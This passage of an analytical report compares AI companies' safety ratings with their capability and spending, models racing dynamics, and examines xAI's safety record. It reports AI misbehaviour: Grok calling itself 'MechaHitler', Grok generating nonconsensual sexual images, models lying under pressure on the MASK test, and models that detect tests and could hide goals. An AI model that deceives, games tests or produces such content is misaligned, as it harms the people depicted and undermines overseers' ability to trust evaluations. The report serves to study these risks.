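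By August 13, all of the lower six except Mistral had released a stronger model. xAI and DeepSeek had overtaken Meta, and Z.ai had fallen to eighth of the nine. With the August models and the same safety scores, ρ drops to 0.75 for all nine companies and to 0.14 for the lower six. A random ordering of those six would give a ρ at least that high about 40% of the time.

Even these figures depend on tiny differences in score. DeepSeek was 0.02 points ahead of Meta in August, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If Meta had been just ahead instead, ρ would have been 0.82 for the nine companies and 0.37 for the lower six.

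The August calculation compares safety evidence from June with later capability evidence. This gap probably matters little, because safety practices change more slowly than model rankings, and a company is unlikely to build or lose a safety programme in ten weeks. The fall suggests that the index was a poor predictor of which followers would move up next.

Earlier editions show a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence collected up to November 8. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places, followed by xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The July 2025 edition ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Z.ai is left out here because Epoch has no score for it from that time.

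| Edition of the index | Capability as of | Companies | ρ, all companies | ρ, below the index's top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | mid-July 2025 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| December 2025 | November 8, 2025 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| July 2026 | June 3, 2026 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| July 2026 | August 13, 2026 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

The figures in the last column each cover three to six companies, so none means much alone. The July 2025 result matters more for the objection. xAI had just released Grok 4, which made it the second most capable of the six companies, but its safety rating was well below those of the leading three. Anthropic had the best safety rating but was fourth in capability. ρ was 0.66 before Grok 4 came out.

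In other ratings, the correlation between safety practice and capability ranges from strong to almost none. Nine of the companies that made White House pledges had a model in Epoch's data by the end of 2024, and for them ρ is about 0.92. That group is much more varied than the nine in the AI Safety Index, since it includes Salesforce and Stability AI, whose best models in the data were well over a year old. For the five frontier developers that Stelling and colleagues rated, ρ was 0.50 in early November 2025. Later that month, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and ρ fell to 0.10 even though no company's framework score had changed.

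### Which companies the index includes

The Future of Life Institute mainly chose companies with highly capable models, using a public leaderboard from April 11, 2026. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, the only European company, is last on both lists, which raises the correlation. Without it, ρ for the remaining five companies below the top three is 0.50 in June and −0.50 in August. By August, the companies with better safety ratings of those five tended to have weaker models.

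Moonshot is a more serious omission. In early June, its best model would have put it seventh of ten, so its absence made little difference to the comparison. It released Kimi K3 in July, and by mid-August only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model with a higher ECI score. The AI Safety Index still had no rating for Moonshot.

We can estimate Moonshot's likely effect on the correlation by assuming a rank for it. In August, ρ for ten companies would have been about 0.65 if reviewers had placed Moonshot just below Alibaba, and about 0.48 if they had placed it last. A high safety rating would have kept the correlation strong, but nothing in the index shows whether Moonshot would have earned one.

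### What the raters can and can't see

All these ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them. It also can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models' parameters from theft, because companies rarely reveal it. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 companies they rated zero for this kind of security, but a company could have good reasons not to publish the details.

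This reliance on disclosure could link capability to higher safety ratings. A successful company can pay people to write frameworks, answer questionnaires and prepare long reports on each model. A smaller company that does the same safety work without documenting it will look less careful than it is.

The Current Harms domain is a partial check, because it relies more on benchmark results and documented incidents than on promises. With only that domain's grades, and with tied companies given their average rank, ρ for the nine companies is 0.82 in June and 0.78 in August, so the leading group's advantage does not come only from better documentation. For the lower six, ρ is 0.48 and 0.24, so the match is again much weaker outside the top three. However, some of the domain's indicators, such as watermarks on AI-generated content, have little to do with mass harm, and a more capable model may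 do better on safety benchmarks simply because it understands the questions better.

The institute's survey may also bias the scores. Only five companies answered it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and they have the five highest scores. Answering helps a company's score because one indicator gives credit for taking part and the answers can supply evidence that isn't public. Z.ai and Alibaba are only 0.01 points apart, so Z.ai's participation alone could have decided their order.

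But the survey doesn't seem to have created the correlation with capability, and it may have weakened it. In August, the five companies that answered were in the same order for safety and capability, and so were the four that didn't. The two rankings differed only because Meta and Z.ai had better safety ratings than Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek but weaker models. If answering the survey unfairly raised Meta's and Z.ai's scores, the true correlation could be higher than 0.75. If the companies that answered really were more careful, 0.75 is the right figure. With only nine companies, splitting them into groups after seeing the results can also produce neat patterns by chance.

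The institute's campaigning might affect the scores too. It organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed the statement. Several reviewers have publicly warned about catastrophic risks from AI, and they may favour companies whose leaders talk about those risks. That could change the ranking, whereas being equally harsh on every company would not. Another indicator gives companies credit if their leaders discuss these risks openly, and Anthropic probably gains most from all this.

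Such a bias could affect the order of the top two companies, since Wang and colleagues put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, and Stelling and colleagues found them only one percentage point apart. It is less likely to explain the gap between those two and the rest. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic's military work and its retreat from an earlier pledge to pause.

Outsiders also cannot calculate a margin of error for the safety scores, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. The 0.69-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is probably too large to come from the choice of reviewers, particularly since it appears in every domain. The smaller gaps further down the ranking could easily change with a different panel.

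### Why the leaders might be more careful

Even if the correlation between success and care among the top companies is real, it doesn't show that either causes the other. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

Building more capable models may lead developers to be more careful. Better models attract customers and investors, and the money can fund safety researchers, outside testers and security staff. A company with more users also has more to lose from a public failure. This explanation fits the position of the top three, but not the low ratings of xAI and Meta, which had access to more computing power than almost anyone else.

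Care may also help a company build better models. Some methods developed to make AI follow human intentions also made it more useful, and a company known for taking safety seriously may more easily recruit researchers who care about safety. But if this effect were strong, Anthropic should have had the most capable model more often than it did between 2023 and 2025.

A company's home country could affect both its capability and its rating. American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to chips, and Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary safety commitments, partly because they deal with regulators in other ways. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to help them allow for this, but the summary couldn't fully remove the difference. Ratings and capability could therefore be correlated across countries even if care and capability had no effect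 on each other.

Comparing only the five American-owned companies avoids much of this problem. For them, ρ was 0.90 in both June and August 2026, so differences between countries can't account for the whole pattern. But in July 2025, when Grok 4 ranked second, ρ for the same five was only 0.30. A change that large casts doubt on the claim that the leading developers are reliably more careful.

A company's age may also matter. The index's bottom three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are much older, and Anthropic was founded in 2021. Older companies have had longer to improve their models and set up safety teams. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the White House pledges. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish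 evidence before they were scored, so a lack of time probably doesn't explain the later group's lower scores.

The founders' beliefs are another possible common cause. The founders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic expected AI to become extremely powerful at a time when many researchers did not. That gave them reason both to start early and to worry about the dangers. Such beliefs don't guarantee care, since Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before founding xAI.

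These explanations lead to different predictions about newcomers. If commercial success funds safety work, a careless company that reaches the frontier should become more careful as its revenue grows. If the pattern depends on who founded today's leading companies and when, it could end as soon as another company overtakes them, as xAI nearly did in July 2025.

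## Whether money and computing power make a developer more careful

Rich developers can pay for safety work more easily than poor ones, and they have more to lose if something goes wrong. But among six large American companies, the four with the biggest budgets have worse safety ratings than OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend much less. Money seems to help a developer reach a basic standard of testing and disclosure, but it doesn't reliably lead the developer to exceed that standard.

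### Why a rich developer might take more care

Testing a model properly is expensive. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires the company to test each frontier model before adding safeguards, bring in outside experts, where appropriate, to try to misuse it, check that the safeguards work, and publish a report on the results. Much of this costs about the same whatever the developer's income, so it takes up a smaller share of a rich company's budget.

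A company also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a disaster would cause $50 billion of damage and the developer would be liable for all of it. A developer worth $5 billion would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the bill, while one worth $500 billion would pay in full. A precaution that cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% would save the smaller company $50 million on average and the larger one $500 million. If the precaution cost $200 million, only the larger company would have a financial reason to take it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

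This argument gets weaker as the possible disaster gets larger. If the damage came to $5 trillion, the large company would also go bankrupt after paying a tenth of it. No developer is rich enough to pay for a catastrophe on that scale, so the threat of a lawsuit can't reflect the full cost.

A developer that is well ahead can also spend an extra month on testing and still release its model first. But this freedom comes from its lead, so a rich company with an equally rich rival close behind may not have it.

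### Why money can have the opposite effect

*AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier, and that investors are watching for the spending to pay off. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, at $62 billion over the past year, down 70% from a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter.

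Google had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. A company with obligations like that needs its revenue to keep growing, which makes it harder to hold back an important product for safety reasons. The pressure to release may be greatest on a rich company that has fallen behind, because it has a huge investment to justify and enough staff and chips to catch up.

### How a close race can make the leader less careful

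*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care competing developers would take if care slowed them down. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

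Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

AI companies can see each other's benchmark scores, so the closest match is the version in which every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's capability minus the runner-up's, and let s be the leader's safety level. To win, the runner-up must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so its AI would succeed with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

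s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 reduces the chance to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 removes it.

In this version, how careful the leading team is depends on its lead and on the enmity between the teams. If the top two teams both buy enough chips to raise their capability by the same amount, the risk doesn't change.

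Wealth has more effect if each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more care because they expect to win anyway, much as the objection assumes. With two teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2. With five teams, the same capabilities lead to safety levels of only 0.16 and 0.08, because each team has more rivals to worry about.

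The model assumes that every team has the same values, which leaves out unusually careful or reckless founders. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so teams that finish later affect the risk only by putting pressure on the leader. Nobody can convert Δ into ECI points. Still, new records have typically beaten old ones by only about two ECI points, and the model gives little reason to expect much care from a leader whose rivals are that close.

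### When a laggard cuts corners

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race between two states in which the state that is behind can also cause a disaster. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level after each round. In every round, it can wait or deploy the technology at any power up to its knowledge level. More power gives it a better chance of winning. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge carries a disaster risk of δ₀, and staying one level below the limit reduces that risk to δ₁. At level 3 there is no risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both lose 1 if there is a disaster.

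Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. If the laggard deploys now, it faces the higher risk, δ₀. If it waits until it reaches level 2, it can deploy technology of the same power at the lower risk, δ₁. Its choice depends on how much it minds losing and how well its cruder technology works. Let w be the chance that an attempt with level-1 power ends the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. Under certain conditions on the risks and the speed of progress, Stafford and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on e × w and a threshold τ:

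| Value of e × w | What happens in the safest equilibrium |
|---|---|
| At most 2δ₁ | Both states wait until the technology is safe |
| Between 2δ₁ and τ | The laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up |
| Above τ | The laggard deploys at once, and the race becomes safer if it catches up |

A developer that is behind in the race waits if its technology is weak, but takes risks if its technology is capable and it badly wants to win. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the race before the other developer causes a disaster. Money that improves a trailing developer's technology without closing its gap with the leader can make that developer more dangerous.

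Spending on safety can also backfire. In one example with e = 0.3, the laggard held back its most powerful version when deploying it carried a disaster risk of between 17% and 20%. Below 17%, both states always deployed their most powerful version. A modest safety improvement that brought the risk below 17% could therefore lead the laggard to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

AI companies differ from these states in some important ways. A company can make good money in second place, so losing may matter less to it. Weaker developers also keep releasing AI systems when they have no hope of leading, whereas in the model a weak laggard waits. The model probably fits best when a company's leaders believe that the first developer to build very powerful AI will take everything.

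### Spending compared with safety ratings

The table compares spending in 2026 with two of the outside ratings of safety practice. The first four figures are the capital spending plans that Fitzgerald collected, and the last two are Epoch AI's estimates of spending on compute.

| Company | Spending in 2026 | Safety framework score | White House pledges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 18% | 66.7% |
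| Google | $195–205 billion | 20% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 18% | 73.3% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 21% | 66.7% |
| OpenAI | about $50 billion | 33% | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter | 34% | 80.0% |

Companies that spend more tend to have lower ratings. The rank correlation with spending is −0.90 for the framework score and −0.64 for the pledges.

The real relationship is probably weaker, because the biggest spenders build data centres for other companies to use. About two-thirds of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter went to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. The ratings are also at least a year older than the spending figures. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that the biggest spenders are the most careful.

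The AI Safety Index gives some support to a weaker version of that idea. Of the nine companies it rates, the top four are all among the five with the most compute. The remaining one, xAI, ranks seventh. But all five are American and the other four companies are not, so their home country could explain the pattern instead.

Some small companies have made commitments that much richer ones have not. In December 2025, METR compared twelve safety frameworks. Magic, a coding start-up, and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, both set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development. Nvidia set no capability thresholds, and Amazon set no conditions for halting development. Such commitments are easy to make for a developer like Magic, whose models may never get close to the thresholds.

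### Meta's fall and return

Meta was rich throughout the past three years, but its standing among AI developers and its safety rules both changed. In July 2024, it released the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which was then close to the frontier. In February 2025, it published its first safety framework and said it intended to keep releasing models openly (Meta, 2025).

Llama then fell out of favour. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a middling reception from users and in independent rankings. In mid-2025, Meta set up a new laboratory and rebuilt its AI work from scratch. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said its new methods could produce a model as capable as its previous one, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, a shortage of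 computing power had not held Meta back.

Muse Spark was a closed model, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that open models would follow. Meta replaced its safety framework on the day it released Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version significantly more rigorous.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label for "critical" risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
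| Label for "high" risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Who may use a critical-risk model | A small number of experts | Unspecified, with tighter access controls |
| Loss of human control | Not covered | Covered |
| Reporting | Plans to keep sharing research papers and model cards | A safety report for each frontier release |

The new labels sound much weaker, but the rules behind them have changed less. Both versions let Meta continue once it has reduced the risk to a moderate level. The new version may also apply to some models earlier, because a model can now reach the critical level if developing it further could "substantially contribute" to a route to catastrophe. The 2025 version required that the model would "uniquely enable" one. But Meta's chief AI officer, who leads its AI development, also oversees the safety process and must approve each model's deployment,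 so Meta has no independent check on the decision.

The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed account of possible threats, and moved it from sixth place to fourth in the AI Safety Index between December 2025 and July 2026. It also lists Meta among the companies that weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and criticises it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

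Meta soon had to apply the new rules to a model that crossed one of its danger thresholds. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta had judged the risks of the first Muse Spark acceptable. In July, Meta (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.1 was "high risk" before safeguards, though not for loss of control. It released the model after concluding that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

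Meta then returned to open weights. In August, it released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). In October, Meta offered its most capable models, described in its *Muse Wonder* (2026), through its own services. It had trained them at a gigawatt-scale data centre. Three days after offering them, it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters and can run on Apple's desktop computers.

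*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's framework. But Meta can't filter or monitor what people do with a model on their own computers, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. The model's safety therefore depends much more on its underlying capabilities.

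Meta had plenty of money under both frameworks, so wealth alone can't explain why its rules changed. More capable models probably gave it more reason to test, and new laws gave it more reason to publish the results. Meta only partly fits the prediction that a rich developer that has fallen behind will cut corners. While it was catching up, it published more about its tests and kept its first new model closed. Its return to open weights looks more like a response to competition, since Chinese developers had the strongest open-weight models at the time.

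### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the code is so far evidence only of the company's intentions.

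Microsoft may also find these rules easier to accept than a leading developer would, because it could survive having a less capable model of its own. It earns most of its money from software and cloud services, and it sells access to other companies' models. In this respect, wealth may make it easier for a developer to be careful.

Amazon plans to spend more than any of the others but has made weaker commitments. Under its framework, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" if a model crosses a critical threshold. According to METR's comparison, Microsoft's framework sets conditions for halting a model's development, while Amazon's sets them only for halting deployment. Amazon has also released its Ergo model with open weights. The AI Safety Index rates neither Amazon nor Microsoft, so there is less outside evidence about their conduct than about Meta's.

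### Laws that apply only to large developers

State laws are starting to require more disclosure from wealthy developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties above the same revenue threshold from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Developers in New York will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

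The fines are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, and Meta spent more than that on capital projects every four minutes in the third quarter. But a published framework lets regulators, journalists and employees check the company's conduct against it.

Under these laws, a rich developer may publish a framework only because it has to, while a smaller one that is just as careful may publish nothing. That would add to the bias in ratings based on public documents, even if wealth has no effect on motives. This may already be happening. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

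The laws can't explain all of the earlier disclosure. Twenty companies had promised to publish frameworks under an agreement that began at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

SB 53 may also encourage weaker promises. The law requires a developer to comply with whatever it publishes, which gives it a reason to replace a clear promise to stop with a promise to use "sufficient" safeguards, which is easier to keep. Meta dropped the words "Stop development" three months after the law took effect. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one, since Anthropic also softened its commitments and gave competition as the reason.

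Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If the auditors can see how a company actually tests and protects its models, the law could make large developers more careful whatever their motives.

### Founders, home country and business model

The founders' early worries about advanced AI explain OpenAI's and Anthropic's high ratings better than money does. But a founder's aims don't determine how a company will behave later. For example, Meta moved from open models to closed ones and back again, all under Zuckerberg.

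Strict regulation at home isn't enough to make a developer careful either. The European Union regulates AI more heavily than most places, yet the French company Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index. The rules may have more effect in future, because the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence for the index.

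A company's business model affects which safeguards it can use. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, so they can monitor customers, block accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. They also have a commercial reason to keep their best models closed, since releasing the weights would give away their main product. Meta and Amazon can release open weights more easily because Meta earns most of its money from advertising and Amazon can charge customers for the computing power they use to run a free model.

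## xAI: large resources and thin safety commitments

Elon Musk's company xAI had money, computing power and a founder who had warned about the dangers of AI since 2014. But when it released a model in July 2025 that nearly matched the best in the world, it published no safety results. Under the safety framework it adopted a month later, xAI could release a model that lied in almost half the cases on an honesty test. xAI has since improved its testing, but its written promises have become vaguer.

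### How xAI approached the frontier

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. The company raised about $12 billion in 2024, another $10 billion in equity and debt in mid-2025, and $20 billion in January 2026. Its first large computing cluster, Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, began operating in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia chips and doubled within months. xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed the combined company in February 2026. The deal gave SpaceX several AI data centres and the Grok models, as Deutscher notes in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026).

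xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 on July 9. It reported that Grok 4, using tools such as web search, answered 38.6% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, Google's best model had managed 26.9% and OpenAI's o3 24.9%. The 38.6% came from xAI's own testing, but Epoch AI's index also put Grok 4 within a point of the record. The company had drawn almost level with the leaders less than two and a half years after it started.

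xAI has not come as close to the frontier since. Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was about six months behind. On September 21, SpaceX released Grok 4.7, which it said beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal and chip-design tasks but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design. Musk said on November 10 that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (November 2026) reports that Musk ranked Grok 4.8 below Claude Opus 5.5. At the end of November, it was still in testing and had no release date, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

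### Grok 4's missing safety report

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI promised to be open about its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. It published no safety report for Grok 4 or earlier versions, as Nolan describes in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Google and OpenAI had also released models before their safety reports were ready, but they had usually published some safety information about their most powerful models.

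xAI published the results six weeks after the release, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), and the most worrying were in biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 22.1%, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's API for developers and 71% in its web app. On a second test, which involves finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, it scored 47% through the API and 44% in the web app, compared with 38.4% for experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern but judged the model's overall risk to be low with safeguards in place.

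The exact virology figure is uncertain, because the 2025 results cover only questions without images and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists Grok 4 at 55%. Even 55% is more than twice the experts' average and above o3's score. High scores on such tests don't show that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help. But in the spring and summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated new models as potentially dangerous in biology, as a precaution. xAI had a model with comparable knowledge at almost the same time and announced no danger level for it.

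Its protections also seem to have arrived late. People outside the company who tried Grok 4 in its first weeks reported that it had few effective safeguards against misuse. By the time it published the model card, xAI said it had added filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons, along with a system prompt (instructions the model receives before every conversation) telling it to refuse clearly criminal requests. If the early reports were right, the public had a model with expert-level virology knowledge for several weeks before most of these protections were added, and a careful competitor's lead in biology would have done little to protect people during that time.

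### Public failures and departures

On July 8, 2025, the day before Grok 4 launched, the version of Grok then running on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been too eager to please. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that xAI's team did not mention the episode during the hour-long launch. The company apologised and blamed the wording of Grok's system prompt. It then found related problems in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said.

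Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, relayed an objection to xAI's explanation from another developer, Ian Bicking. Bicking argued that a small change to the system prompt does not make other companies' models racist, so xAI's underlying safety training must have been weak even if the prompt did cause the outburst.

A more serious failure followed around the end of the year, when X users got Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent, some of which appeared to show children. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations. X then restricted the editing of images of real people.

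Neither failure involved a capability for mass harm, and a company could be careless about offensive content but strict about weapons. But both failures were easy to foresee, and xAI dealt with them only after the public had seen the results. That makes it harder to trust the company to catch dangers that are rarer and less visible.

xAI also lost many experienced people. By February 2026, half of its 12 founders had left, including Igor Babuschkin, who went on to start an investment firm that backs AI safety research. Several of the few staff who worked on safety left around the end of 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have had more safety staff than outsiders could see. On its page *Trust & Safety*, xAI says that it is actively hiring safety researchers.

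### What the frameworks require

In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The revision took six months, so the company released Grok 4 before it had a finished policy. It has published three versions since the draft, on August 20 (xAI, 2025), December 30 (xAI, 2025), and June 30 (xAI, 2026).

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
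|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | Same | No figure |
| Honesty | The model must lie in fewer than half of the cases on the MASK test | Same | No figure |
| General condition | None | None | xAI must judge the risks acceptable before it develops, releases or uses a model |
| Can expected benefits outweigh a bad test result? | Yes, for some releases | Yes, for some releases | Clause removed |
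| Use inside the company | No review required | Review of catastrophic risks before wide use | Covered by the general condition |
| Thieves that security should stop | Motivated groups other than states | Same | Also insiders and state-backed groups |

The two numerical limits were the only firm conditions for release in the August version. Most of the other measures were optional. For example, the document stated that xAI "may" shut down a system if it learned that the system was about to contribute to a catastrophe. Nothing in the document required the company to stop developing a model.

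The December version kept the limits and took effect alongside California's SB 53. It added regular audits by the managers responsible for each risk. They work for xAI, so the audits are not independent. The Future of Life Institute considered the limits effectively non-binding because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release.

The June version is stricter in some ways. It applies to the development of a model as well as its release, adds large-scale manipulation to the list of risks, and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. But it no longer states what level of risk is acceptable. An outsider could have checked whether xAI was breaking the August rule by reading a single number in a model card, while the June rule depends on xAI's own judgment of whether its model is too dangerous.

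xAI's safety claims are difficult to check. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model is below the safety thresholds for biological and chemical knowledge in xAI's framework. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the experts' average, but the published framework contains no threshold to compare that score with.

The yearly assessment also looks infrequent given xAI's release plans. Two days before the June framework took effect, Musk announced that a model trained from scratch would come out every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The framework allows smaller evaluations when a model changes but does not require them. In practice, xAI published model cards for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, and it did not keep to the monthly schedule.

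xAI dropped its figures six months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the law's incentive to make vaguer promises. European rules probably mattered too. The June version borrows much of its wording from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it came out a month before the European Commission could start issuing fines.

### The limit on lying

MASK, the test behind the honesty limit, contains 1,000 questions. For each one, the model is asked for the same fact first in a situation where lying would be useful and then in a neutral setting. In one case, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives consistently in neutral settings. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies.

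xAI published the 50% limit on the same day as Grok 4's result, which was 43%. It had probably seen the result when it chose the limit. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because a model that avoids the question has not lied. The earlier Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions, answered honestly on 14% and did neither on the other 23%. A model could therefore pass even if it gave honest answers much less than half of the time.

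Critics' deeper objection was that the test has little to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides them until it can act. Such a model would have a strong reason to answer honestly during a test, and today's models can often detect tests. MASK mostly measures whether a model will say something false because its instructions push it to, which is closer to excessive obedience than to a hidden goal. A model could also be perfectly honest and still pursue the wrong goals. By this argument, a limit of 5% would have been nearly as uninformative as 50%.

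The argument is convincing, and xAI accepted part of it. In its August framework, xAI warned that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested. It also described the test as only an example of what it might measure and planned to add further limits. No company has a test that can rule out hidden goals, so a developer needs other protections, such as monitoring what a model does inside the company and restricting what it can access. The August framework contained very little of either.

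The limit did not hold for long, even as a rule about lying. About a week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company said the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those reasons are sensible for a chatbot, but agents that write and run code are central to most accounts of how people could lose control of AI. The limit made no exception for programming models. xAI might have relied on the clause about benefits outweighing risks, which would mean the limit was never firm.

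Later results are not comparable with the original ones. xAI used a modified version of MASK for Grok 4.20, which scored 27%. For Grok 4.6 it stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role, and the rate fell to 1.9%. Leaving out role-play makes the test more meaningful, since playing a role is not lying, but nobody can now tell how much of the fall from 43% came from a more honest model.

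### Better testing since 2025

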